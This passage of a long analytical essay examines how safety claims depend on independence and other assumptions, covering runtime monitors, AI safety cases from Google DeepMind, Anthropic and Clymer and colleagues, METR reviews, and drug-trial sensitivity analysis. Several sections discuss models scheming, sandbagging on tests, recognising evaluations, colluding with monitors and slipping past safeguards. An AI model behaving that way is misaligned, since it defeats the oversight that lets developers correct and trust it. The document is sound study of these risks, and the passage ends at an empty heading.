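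Extra knowledge can make testing possible again. If the conditioning variable takes only a few values, such as "cold" and "mild", the analyst can run an ordinary test within each. Knowing the exact distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable also helps. The analyst may know this distribution if, for example, an algorithm chose the logged actions with recorded probabilities.

Otherwise, the analyst has to assume that the relationships of ice and fog to temperature are regular enough to estimate. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts ice from temperature and fog from temperature, multiplies the two prediction errors for each night, and checks whether the average product is zero. The false alarm rate approaches the intended rate if the product of the two estimated relationships' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of nights. With 10,000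 nights, for example, two equal mean squared errors would each have to be well below 0.01. If both predictions miss part of the effect of temperature, the part they miss can look like dependence between ice and fog. The test can also miss real dependence, because ice and fog may occur together more often than expected at some temperatures and less often at others, and these differences can cancel in the average.

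Factored MDPs depend on this kind of assumption. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's check tests another example, that a hidden cause has no memory. When the recorded states are continuous, a finding of no memory relies on further assumptions about how regular the relationships between variables are.

An alternative is to use methods that tolerate some violation of their assumptions. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for algorithms that infer hidden variables, such as a patient's disease, from data such as a chest X-ray. Earlier methods assume that different parts of the image are independent given the disease. But how deeply the patient breathes in affects many parts at once, and may itself depend on the disease. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, the hidden variables remain recoverable up to a reversible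 transformation if the violation is below a threshold, which works like a breakdown value. Above the threshold, the error is at most proportional to the size of the violation. On synthetic data, the new method did substantially better than one that assumed conditional independence.

### Assumptions that a log cannot refute

Some false assumptions cannot be detected from the data. The delivery robot's log came from an operator who could see approaching cars, so a policy that always crosses at once would have a collision rate of 5 percent, not the 2 percent logged for immediate crossings. But the log would be the same if the operator had decided by tossing a coin and every immediate crossing had a 2 percent chance of a collision. In that case, 2 percent would be the correct rate for the new policy. No statistical test can distinguish these two cases from the log, even with unlimited data.

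An experiment can detect the false assumption if the robot decides at random when to cross, because hidden information no longer influences the choice. A few hundred crossings would probably be enough to distinguish a 5 percent collision rate from a 2 percent one, but at the higher rate, 300 crossings would cause about 15 collisions unless someone stood ready to stop the robot.

| Assumption | Can data refute it? |
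|---|---|
| Ice and fog are independent | Yes, with joint records |
| Two monitors miss independently | Yes, but ruling out a harmful overlap takes about 1/p trials |
| Components change independently given continuous parents | Only with further assumptions |
| No hidden cause affects both action and outcome | Not from a log alone, but an experiment can |
| A patient's outcomes under surgery and medication have a correlation of 0.7 | No, not even with an experiment |

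For the last row, and for the hidden cause when an experiment is too dangerous, the analyst can only vary a sensitivity parameter. Recorded variables may provide a rough benchmark for it.

### A learned structure that was never there

Sometimes a simple inspection would reveal the problem. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) re-examines and withdraws the main result of the paper's earlier version. The planner in the paper simulates each candidate action with a learned model of the world and discards actions whose predicted outcomes are unsafe. The model was supposed to learn a causal graph, a map of which variables affect others. In the earlier version, the planner violated the safety limit in 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent when it used a Transformer, a general-purpose neural network with no such graph. Madapathi had credited this 36-fold improvement to the model's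 causal reasoning.

When Madapathi reran the experiments, the learned graph was empty in every run. The earlier version had scored the graph by counting the edges on which it differed from the true graph, and had treated a score of 8 as a sign of precise learning. But the true graph had 8 edges, so an empty graph scores 8. Each possible edge had started exactly at the cut-off for inclusion, and penalties meant to simplify the graph had then pushed all of them below it.

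The planner had looked safe because the task didn't require a graph. Every candidate action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so the model only had to predict that a variable would have the value it was set to. The unsafe values were also outside the range of the training data, and the Transformer extrapolated badly. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6 to 2.0 percent.

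The new experiments use a task in which actions can cause harm only indirectly, through other variables. The corrected model works directly with the observed variables and learned the true graph exactly in every run with 10 variables. Its score is 0 if it does as well as a planner given the true dynamics, and 1 if it does no better than a planner that predicts that actions change nothing.

| Planner's model | Withdrawn result | Corrected score, 10 variables | Corrected score, 20 variables |
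|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Best model without causal structure | 18% (Transformer) | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Causal model with every possible edge kept | – | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The last row uses a graph with every possible edge, which rules nothing out, so it shows how much the learned graph contributes. With 20 variables, most of the advantage remains in that row, so it seems to come mainly from modelling each variable separately. The graph mattered more for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. For those actions, the score with 20 variables was 0.40 with the learned graph and 0.53 with every edge kept. These results come from small synthetic worlds with the same mathematical form as the causal model, which favours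 that model.

Whenever a safety claim relies on learned structure, an assessor can inspect the structure, then remove it and see whether the result changes.

### Combining monitors for several assumptions

Conditions can change after deployment, so some developers also monitor assumptions while the system runs. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) prove that a system is safe under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, and combine these estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies.

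One test system is a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The proof assumes that the vehicle's position and heading are within a verified region and that it moves as its model predicts. A stuck fin violates the assumption about movement. When at least one assumption was false, the vehicle stayed safe only 6 percent of the time, so the assumptions were worth monitoring.

The simplest way to combine the two estimates is to multiply them. Ruchkin and colleagues measured how well the product separated safe from unsafe cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the underwater vehicle, the product scored 0.82, compared with 0.80 and 0.66 for the separate monitors. For a simulated car that had to climb a hill, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 and 0.67. In both cases, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in its worst confidence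 range.

Multiplication requires an independence assumption of its own, namely that the monitored assumptions are independent given the combined confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues call this "conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations". Whether a shared cause is dangerous actually depends on how the proof uses the assumptions. Suppose each of two assumptions holds with probability 0.9:

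| Dependence between violations | Both assumptions hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Never occur together | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Always occur together | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When a shared cause can make both assumptions fail, treating them as independent gives the wrong probability that the proof holds. The estimate is too low if the proof needs both assumptions, as in the two simulations, and too high if either is enough, as with redundant sensors.

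When the proof needs both assumptions to hold, dropping the requirement that they be independent only slightly weakens the guarantee. Ruchkin and colleagues show that if the confidences of two perfectly calibrated monitors multiply to x, both assumptions hold with probability at least x² when the assumptions are independent, and at least 2x − 1 when they may not be. At x = 0.9, the bound falls from 0.81 to 0.80. Both bounds also require that the combined confidence add no information about an assumption beyond what its own monitor provides.

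### Accumulating evidence against a certificate

Newer monitors accumulate evidence over a whole run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a certificate function B learned from data. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and should not increase on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting value of B. The monitor tests whether B increases on average under the actual dynamics.

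The evidence starts at 1. After each step, the monitor multiplies it by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is the size of a bet chosen before the step. With λ = 5, a rise of 0.02 multiplies the evidence by 1.1 and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.9. If the condition on B holds, the factor averages at most 1, and the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5 percent, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. The guarantee holds even if the steps aren't independent, because the condition concerns the average next change given everything so far.

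The absence of an alarm does not show that the system is safe. λ can be at most 1/B, or the evidence could become negative. A steady rise of B from 0.1 to 1 can therefore multiply the evidence by at most 10, so the system could leave the safe region without reaching the alarm threshold of 20. One such exit would not contradict the certificate, because a starting value of 0.1 allows one run in ten to leave the safe region. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of harm.

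The developer can lower the threshold early in a run to get earlier alarms, but must accept more false ones. If the threshold starts at about 7.4 and rises to 20 over 400 steps, the limit on the chance of a false alarm increases from 5 to about 14 percent. Cao and colleagues prove that no preset threshold that ever falls below 20 can guarantee the 5 percent limit in all cases. This limit applies to each run separately. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5 percent, the developer could raise the threshold to 2,000, but this would make real violations harder to detect.

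Cao and colleagues also tested their monitors on a learned policy that turns images and language instructions into robot actions. Each alarm triggered a predefined intervention, which reduced the number of unsafe runs. The monitors added only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### Detection delay

The delay before an alarm depends on how much evidence each observation adds. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives an example in which the false-alarm rate is 1 percent and the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.05 per observation. The expected delay is then ln(100)/0.05, or about 92 observations.

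At the same false-alarm rate, the delivery robot's monitor would take about 130 nights to detect that ice and fog coincide on 2.5 percent of nights rather than 0.25 percent, since each night adds about 0.035 on average to its running total. By then, ice and fog will have coincided about three times. If the monitor counts collisions, the robot will already have hit something on each of those nights. A monitor that uses weather records could instead run before the robot goes out. If both rates were a thousand times lower, the alarm would take about a thousand times as many nights, but it would still come after ice and fog had coincided about three times. For catastrophic failures, a monitor therefore has to track something that changes before the harm occurs.

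This calculation assumes that the monitor is designed for the change that actually happens. If the system drifts in an unexpected direction, the evidence can stop growing, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* points out. A worst-case bound in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) shows that the delay is shorter for stronger violations, but longer when the shift comes late because the monitor first has to overcome the evidence from the safe period before it.

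### When the monitor's own assumption fails

Monitors based on conformal prediction usually require exchangeable data. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines such monitors on models that keep adapting to new data while in use. On independent synthetic data, alarms stayed within the expected range. On the adapting models, the monitor raised an alarm in all 180 runs, so a developer could not use it to identify the dangerous ones. A published variant that reweights the calibration data to correct for changes in the inputs did not help, and its median alarm came just as early.

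*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) found a similar problem with monitors of real forecasts. Switching to another detector did not solve it, because that detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The automatic responses to the alarms also did harm. The measured benefit came from a separate, more robust way of updating the forecasts. The paper recommends that developers report how often a monitor raises alarms on clean data, along with checks for dependence.

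A monitor does not always need to assume independence, but its error rates are valid only if the assumptions it does make are true. Cao and colleagues avoid assuming exchangeability by testing the certificate's own condition, which already allows for dependence on the past.

### Acting before the evidence is in

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that, for each monitored assumption, developers specify the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. They should also plan for the monitor itself to fail, for example because its information is out of date or because operators receive too many alerts.

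A system can also be cautious before any alarm. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer start with several models of the environment and allow only actions that are provably safe under all of them. When observations contradict a model, the system discards it, which may make more actions available. The delivery robot could start with one model in which ice and fog are independent and another in which they share a cause, and stay in on risky nights until the data rule out the shared cause.

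Slow detection then reduces performance instead of safety. The guarantee still requires that one of the initial models be accurate and that some action always be safe under every remaining model. If the true cause of harm is missing from all the models, the system may not detect this until an observation contradicts the last remaining model.

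## What do AI safety cases say about their own assumptions?

Fulton and Platzer's guarantee requires one of the initial models to be accurate, which no monitor can confirm in advance. Outsiders can question an assumption like this only if the developer writes it down. Developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to write down their assumptions in safety cases and similar reports.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The top-level claim is broad, for example that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Arguments divide it into narrower claims until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. A side-claim explains why the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one, for instance because they cover every route to harm. Reviewers then search for defeaters, doubts that would undermine a step of the argument if justified.

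*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems in general, to a case about cyberattacks. It is an inability case, which argues that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Under Assurance 2.0, a single unresolved defeater leaves the affected claim, and every claim above it, unsupported. The logic must be sound before the assessor calculates how much confidence the evidence gives.

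### How confidence passes up the argument

Barrett and colleagues work through one fragment of the case. It claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. For illustration, they assign confidences to the three claims below it:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 0.6 |
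| Staff update the safety case within 5 days of detection | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top-level claim becoming false | 0.8 |

The argument needs all three, and Assurance 2.0 offers two rules for combining their confidences. The product rule multiplies them, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43. The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts, 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, which leaves a confidence of 0.3. The fragment also has four side-claims, each with some doubt. Including them lowers the product to 0.2 and raises the total doubt above 1, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of zero.

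Only the product rule assumes independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that both rules do. The sum-of-doubts rule holds however the failures are related, as does the bound that Schnitzer and colleagues use to combine their intervals. With no assumption about dependence, the confidence that all three claims hold is between 0.3 and 0.6, where 0.6 is the confidence in the weakest claim.

Confidence falls quickly as a case grows. If every claim has a confidence of 99 percent and the argument needs all of them, the overall confidence is:

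| Number of claims | Lower bound, any dependence | Independent claims | Upper bound, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 93.2% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 500 | 0% | 0.7% | 99% |

A more thorough case tends to get a lower score because each additional claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the score by hand when a case proceeds in many small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce. A reader who sees only the adjusted score also can't tell what the assessor believed about dependence.

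To reach 95 percent confidence in the fragment, each of its seven parts would need 99.27 percent confidence if we assume independence and 99.29 percent if we don't, so dropping the assumption barely raises the requirement here. Barrett and colleagues expect even this level to be extremely difficult to reach for any of the claims, and the fragment is only a small part of a full case.

The three claims are not really independent, because the same budget, staff and research may support the monitoring, the updates and the shutdown. If a budget cut would make all three fail together, the product rule is too pessimistic, as it would be for any argument that needs all of its claims to be true. If money for monitoring had to come from the shutdown team, a fixed budget could make the rule too optimistic. The sum-of-doubts rule covers both cases.

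Neither rule helps if the separate confidences are wrong for the same reason. Suppose all seven figures depend on the safety team keeping its present staff, and the overall confidence is 95 percent if it does. If there is a 10 percent chance of layoffs, and the argument would give no support for the conclusion after them, the overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. A decision-maker who requires 90 percent can tolerate at most a 5.3 percent chance of layoffs.

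Barrett and colleagues propose a way to obtain the separate figures that could introduce such a shared error. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They use language models in place of the experts, which makes the procedure easier to repeat. But Kohli's nine judges provided only about two independent votes, so agreement among several models may be weak evidence that their estimate is right.

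A Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each claim depends on others, can represent shared staff and budgets directly. Barrett and colleagues mention this option, but it requires many more probabilities, which the assessor would also have to estimate by judgement.

### Two arguments for the same claim

Barrett and colleagues suggest that supporting a single claim with several different arguments might improve confidence. The independence of those arguments then matters far more, because they work like redundant safeguards.

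Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro addresses scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. The company claims that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

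Suppose, for illustration, that the tests have a 10 percent chance of being wrong about stealth and the same chance of being wrong about situational awareness. If these errors are independent, the chance that both conclusions are wrong is 1 percent. But a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If there is a 5 percent chance of sandbagging, and sandbagging would make both conclusions wrong, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 5.3 percent, even though the chance of error on each ability is still 10 percent.

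A team of six led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months on an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found no proof that the model had not been sandbagging and concluded that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggests.

The reviewers considered how much more likely each set of results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They didn't publish these likelihood ratios, partly because the pieces of evidence overlap, so the ratios can't simply be multiplied together. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tests, but only weakly support the claim that matters, which is that it lacks such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts for situational awareness.

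The team also questioned the side-claim that severe harm requires both abilities. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Both times, a single bad change passed through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it. The safety case assumes that ordinary oversight would stop a change that causes severe harm, and these incidents show that it can fail to. Because both were accidents, they don't show that a model could sabotage a system on purpose without stealth.

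Google DeepMind's argument relies partly on the fact that ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. The reviewers reply that AI systems work faster and on a larger scale than employees, and that their failures are more correlated. Many copies of one model might make the same mistake at the same time, which rarely happens with employees.

The reviewers praise the case for its clear structure, its published tests and its openness about some of its defeaters. But Google DeepMind neither quantifies the risks that remain nor explains why they are acceptable. The reviewers are unsure whether the case informed a deployment decision or was only a research exercise, and they hold it to the stricter standard for a deployment decision.

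### How long a case stays valid

An inability case can become false when the developer improves the model. The reviewers note that developers are trying to build some of the abilities that the case requires the model to lack, such as situational awareness, because these make a model more useful. Yet Google DeepMind's documentation assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold in one round of testing, models developed before the next round will not reach the dangerous level.

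*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* advises reviewers to ask how long a case is supposed to remain valid and why. It also recommends that the case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Such a breakdown condition, stated in words, is useful only if the behaviour would appear before the harm and the model wouldn't hide it.

In the later paper *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a company whose robots work alongside people and which wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The company starts from the same Google DeepMind case, using it as a ready-made component. During the exercise, the team withdraws the inherited argument about oversight and raises new doubts about timing. For example, the agent's abilities might grow during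 the period the claim covers, and taking the agent offline would not remove its code from robots already sold.

According to the paper, developers should list the simplifications in their argument and show that each one is "true enough" for the decision. A typical simplification is that two safeguards fail independently. Their failures are never completely unrelated, but that may not matter if the overlap is small compared with what the decision can tolerate. To show that independence is true enough, a developer would need both a breakdown value and some evidence about the actual overlap.

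### Assumptions written as claims

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents an example safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The top-level claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and a calculation called the uplift model uses their results and expert judgements to estimate the expected harm.

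Clymer and colleagues write their main assumptions as numbered claims, so a reviewer can dispute each one. They include the following:

- The test requests are representative of what people would ask for if they wanted to cause the harm.
- The testers are on average more competent than the novices who might misuse the assistant.
- The model behaves in the tests as it would in deployment.
- The developer can reduce the risk within a month of noticing that it is rising towards T.
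- The safeguards stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is in use.

The estimate relies on all of these claims together, so their doubts add up at worst.

Some structural assumptions are less visible. To make testing easier, the developer measures the effect of account bans separately from the other safeguards. The main testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds a fixed amount of time to their results for each ban they would have received. This assumes that experience with one ban does not help with the next. Suppose a tester needs 30 hours and would have been banned five times, and the separate test finds that each ban adds 6 hours. The total would be 60 hours. But if each ban after the first took only 1 hour to overcome, the total would be 40 hours.

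Because the developer keeps testing after deployment, the case only ever has to cover the next month, a period Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary stand-in for the time a correction would take. They also require the uplift model to bound the harm in that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. This bound assumes that all the safeguards have already failed, so it doesn't depend on how their failures are related. It still depends on the uplift model and on the developer noticing the problem in time.

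### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports that make a similar argument about its own systems. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models, whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions, would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the report and noted that Anthropic extended this conclusion to future models within a specified scope.

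Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" by August 2026, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The last assumption in the list above can fail in this way, since an argument that the classifier worked would not have applied while the classifier wasn't working.

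The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Others concern how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned.

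Anthropic bases its claim about undetected misalignment on four lines of evidence. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given each of the first two, its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" given each of the other two, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and the training the models actually received. From all four, Anthropic concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely", which is stronger than any of the four separate verdicts.

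Several pieces of moderate evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned before any checks, and that an aligned model always passes a check while a misaligned one passes one time in five. After the model passes four checks, the chance that it is misaligned is 0.04 percent if a misaligned model's results are independent. If a misaligned model that passes one check always passes the others too, the chance is 4.8 percent, the same as after the first check.

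One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If models behave well because they recognise a test, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleadingly reassuring for the same reason. Anthropic also warns that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

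In METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

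In theory, a catastrophe would require a capable model, misalignment and a failure of the safeguards, all at once. If each had a probability of 10 percent and they were independent, the risk would be 0.1 percent. If only the limits on capability can be relied on, the risk could be 10 percent. The conclusion may still be right for the models that METR considered, but it would then depend on their limited capability and could stop being true as soon as a more capable model replaced them.

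Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part, although it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Such a right can mislead readers even when a company doesn't use it. If companies blocked unfavourable reviews, the published ones would be more favourable than average, and readers couldn't tell from them how many were missing.

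Anthropic's reports also cover the risk from AI systems that automate research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence in the February 2026 report inadequate. METR noted that the case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It criticised the survey's small sample, wording and lack of detailed answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

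METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A reader who knew only that METR agreed with the rating might have thought the survey was good evidence.

METR had much more access to internal data for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold is supposed to show when an argument needs replacing, so if it's unclear whether a model has crossed it, it's also unclear whether the argument is still valid.

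### Legal duties and breakdown values

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margins they have allowed. They also agree to describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. A developer could meet this last requirement in words, without calculating how far the assumptions can be violated before the justification fails.

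California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The law does not specifically require them to list their structural assumptions or to report how their conclusions would change if one were false.

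Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verifying safety claims, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. She also thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead.

No published AI safety case appears to give a breakdown value for dependence between its claims. Google DeepMind doesn't quantify the risks that its defeaters leave, and Anthropic expresses its main conclusions in words like "low" and "unlikely". Clymer and colleagues' case has a numerical threshold and a model that calculates the expected harm, so an analyst could reduce the measured effort needed to get past the safeguards until the expected harm reached the threshold. If that happened at half the measured effort, the case could tolerate tests that overstated the safeguards'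 strength by a factor of two. In the example with account bans, assuming that every ban takes the same effort to get around would already overstate it by a factor of 1.5.

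## How should an AI safety claim report its dependence on assumptions?

Drug regulators already ask companies for something close to a breakdown value. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies write common guidelines, completed guidance on the subject in 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted it as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

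Under this guideline, a company should state and justify the key assumptions behind its estimate of a drug's effect. It should plan in advance how to check whether the result would hold if those assumptions were wrong. An analysis with many or strong assumptions needs more of these checks. The company should normally change one assumption at a time, so that readers can see which one changed the result, and decide case by case whether to change several together. In its final report, it should say which analyses it planned in advance, which it added while the trial was blinded, and which it added after unblinding.

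The guideline is not legally binding, but the FDA warns that an analysis might not be acceptable for decision-making if the company cannot fully examine what happens when its assumptions fail.

### Tipping points for missing data

FDA mentions tipping-point analysis as one check, which finds how far an assumption must fail before the interpretation of the result changes. Researchers often use it when people drop out of a trial and their outcomes are unknown. *Imputation of Missing Data for Time-to-Event Endpoints Using Retrieved Dropouts* describes it as a search for the point at which statistical significance disappears.

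Suppose 500 smokers receive a new treatment and 500 receive the usual one. A year later, 400 people in each group answer the researchers' call. Of these, 120 in the new-treatment group (30 percent) have quit, compared with 80 in the other group (20 percent). If the people who didn't answer quit at the same rates, the difference is highly significant.

To find the tipping point, the analyst keeps the assumed quit rate at 20 percent for the 100 people on the usual treatment who didn't answer, and lowers it for the 100 on the new treatment who didn't answer. The difference between treatments stays significant at the 5 percent level as long as at least 6 of the latter 100 have quit, so the tipping point is about 6 percent. The quit rate among people on the new treatment who answered was 30 percent. Someone who knows the trial can judge whether not answering is such a strong sign of relapse.

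A common alternative is to count everyone who didn't answer as a smoker. Here that gives quit rates of 24 and 16 percent, still a clearly significant difference. The rule is less cautious than it sounds because it assumes the worst about both groups. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* (Jackson, White and colleagues, 2014) treats it as one case in a wider range of assumptions. In the paper's two example trials, with 489 and 1,758 participants, the size and significance of the effect changed considerably under quite extreme assumptions.

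Some researchers commit to such an analysis before they see the results. The *Statistical analysis plan for the PRO B study*, for a trial in patients with metastatic breast cancer, includes a tipping-point analysis that adjusts the filled-in values by increasing amounts.

### Reporting guidelines and compliance

Other medical guidelines require less. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers randomised trials, tells researchers to report and justify the assumptions their main and sensitivity analyses make about why data are missing. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues provide a 21-item checklist for studies that use existing records to imitate a randomised trial. Researchers should describe the assumptions that replace randomisation, discuss how plausible they are and report the results of all sensitivity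 analyses. The checklist doesn't require a breakdown value, so a study can satisfy it with a few alternative analyses that happen to agree.

Many published studies do not meet even these requirements. *Non-inferiority trials*, a 2016 review, covered 168 trials that tested whether a new treatment was not much worse than an existing one. It found sensitivity analyses of the main outcome in 38 percent of them, and only 27 trials (16 percent) examined assumptions about missing data. *How is missing data handled in cluster randomized controlled trials* (Wu, Jacques and Walters, 2025) reviewed 115 trials that assigned whole groups, such as hospitals or schools, to a treatment. A third reported a sensitivity analysis for missing data, and three quarters did not state what they assumed about why the data were missing.

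Reporting is worse for some non-randomised studies, which depend more on their assumptions. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined 180 trials that compared treated patients with people from outside the trial. Only 17.8 percent included a sensitivity analysis of the main outcome, and 1.1 percent calculated how much bias could have affected it. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* covers 61 studies of patient-reported outcomes. Eighteen considered whether the missing answers might differ systematically from the recorded ones, but 13 did so only informally.

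These reviews suggest that researchers often leave out sensitivity analyses when nobody insists on them. They cover published papers, many older than E9(R1), so they do not show how well drug companies follow the guideline when they apply to a regulator. In *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, only 16 of 49 studies that imitated a randomised trial used any reporting guidance, although the checklist for such studies did not yet exist.

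Unclear definitions also cause problems. Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, collected questions from an industry-sponsored group with more than five years' experience of E9(R1). People interpret the term "supplementary analysis", for example, in at least three ways, one of which changes the method and another the question. A standard for AI would need to define its terms more precisely from the start.

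### A format for AI safety claims

Existing proposals for AI cover parts of such a standard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes AI safety claims as conditional propositions rather than absolute guarantees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they state their essential assumptions. One framework scored 50 percent on this criterion because it acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not spell them out. The paper gives examples of assumptions a developer might have to state, such as that a model's written reasoning is faithful and that the model does not collude with its monitor. It also asks for evidence that the assumptions are justified but does not require a breakdown value.

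The following format is a synthesis of these proposals, the medical rules and the methods of sensitivity analysis, not an existing standard. For each assumption, the developer would give:

- a plain statement that an outsider could dispute
- a sensitivity parameter, with the value that means no violation
- the conclusion as a function of that parameter
- the breakdown value
- measured evidence about how large the violation is likely to be
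- an observable event that would void the claim.

The claim itself needs to be stated just as plainly, because nobody can calculate when it fails without knowing what would count as failure. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above 1 billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" included all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

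A breakdown value also makes a safety margin easier to interpret. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example written for a hypothetical developer, bases its safety margins on the level of uncertainty. Breakdown values would show how wrong each assumption could be before a given margin was too small.

### A worked example

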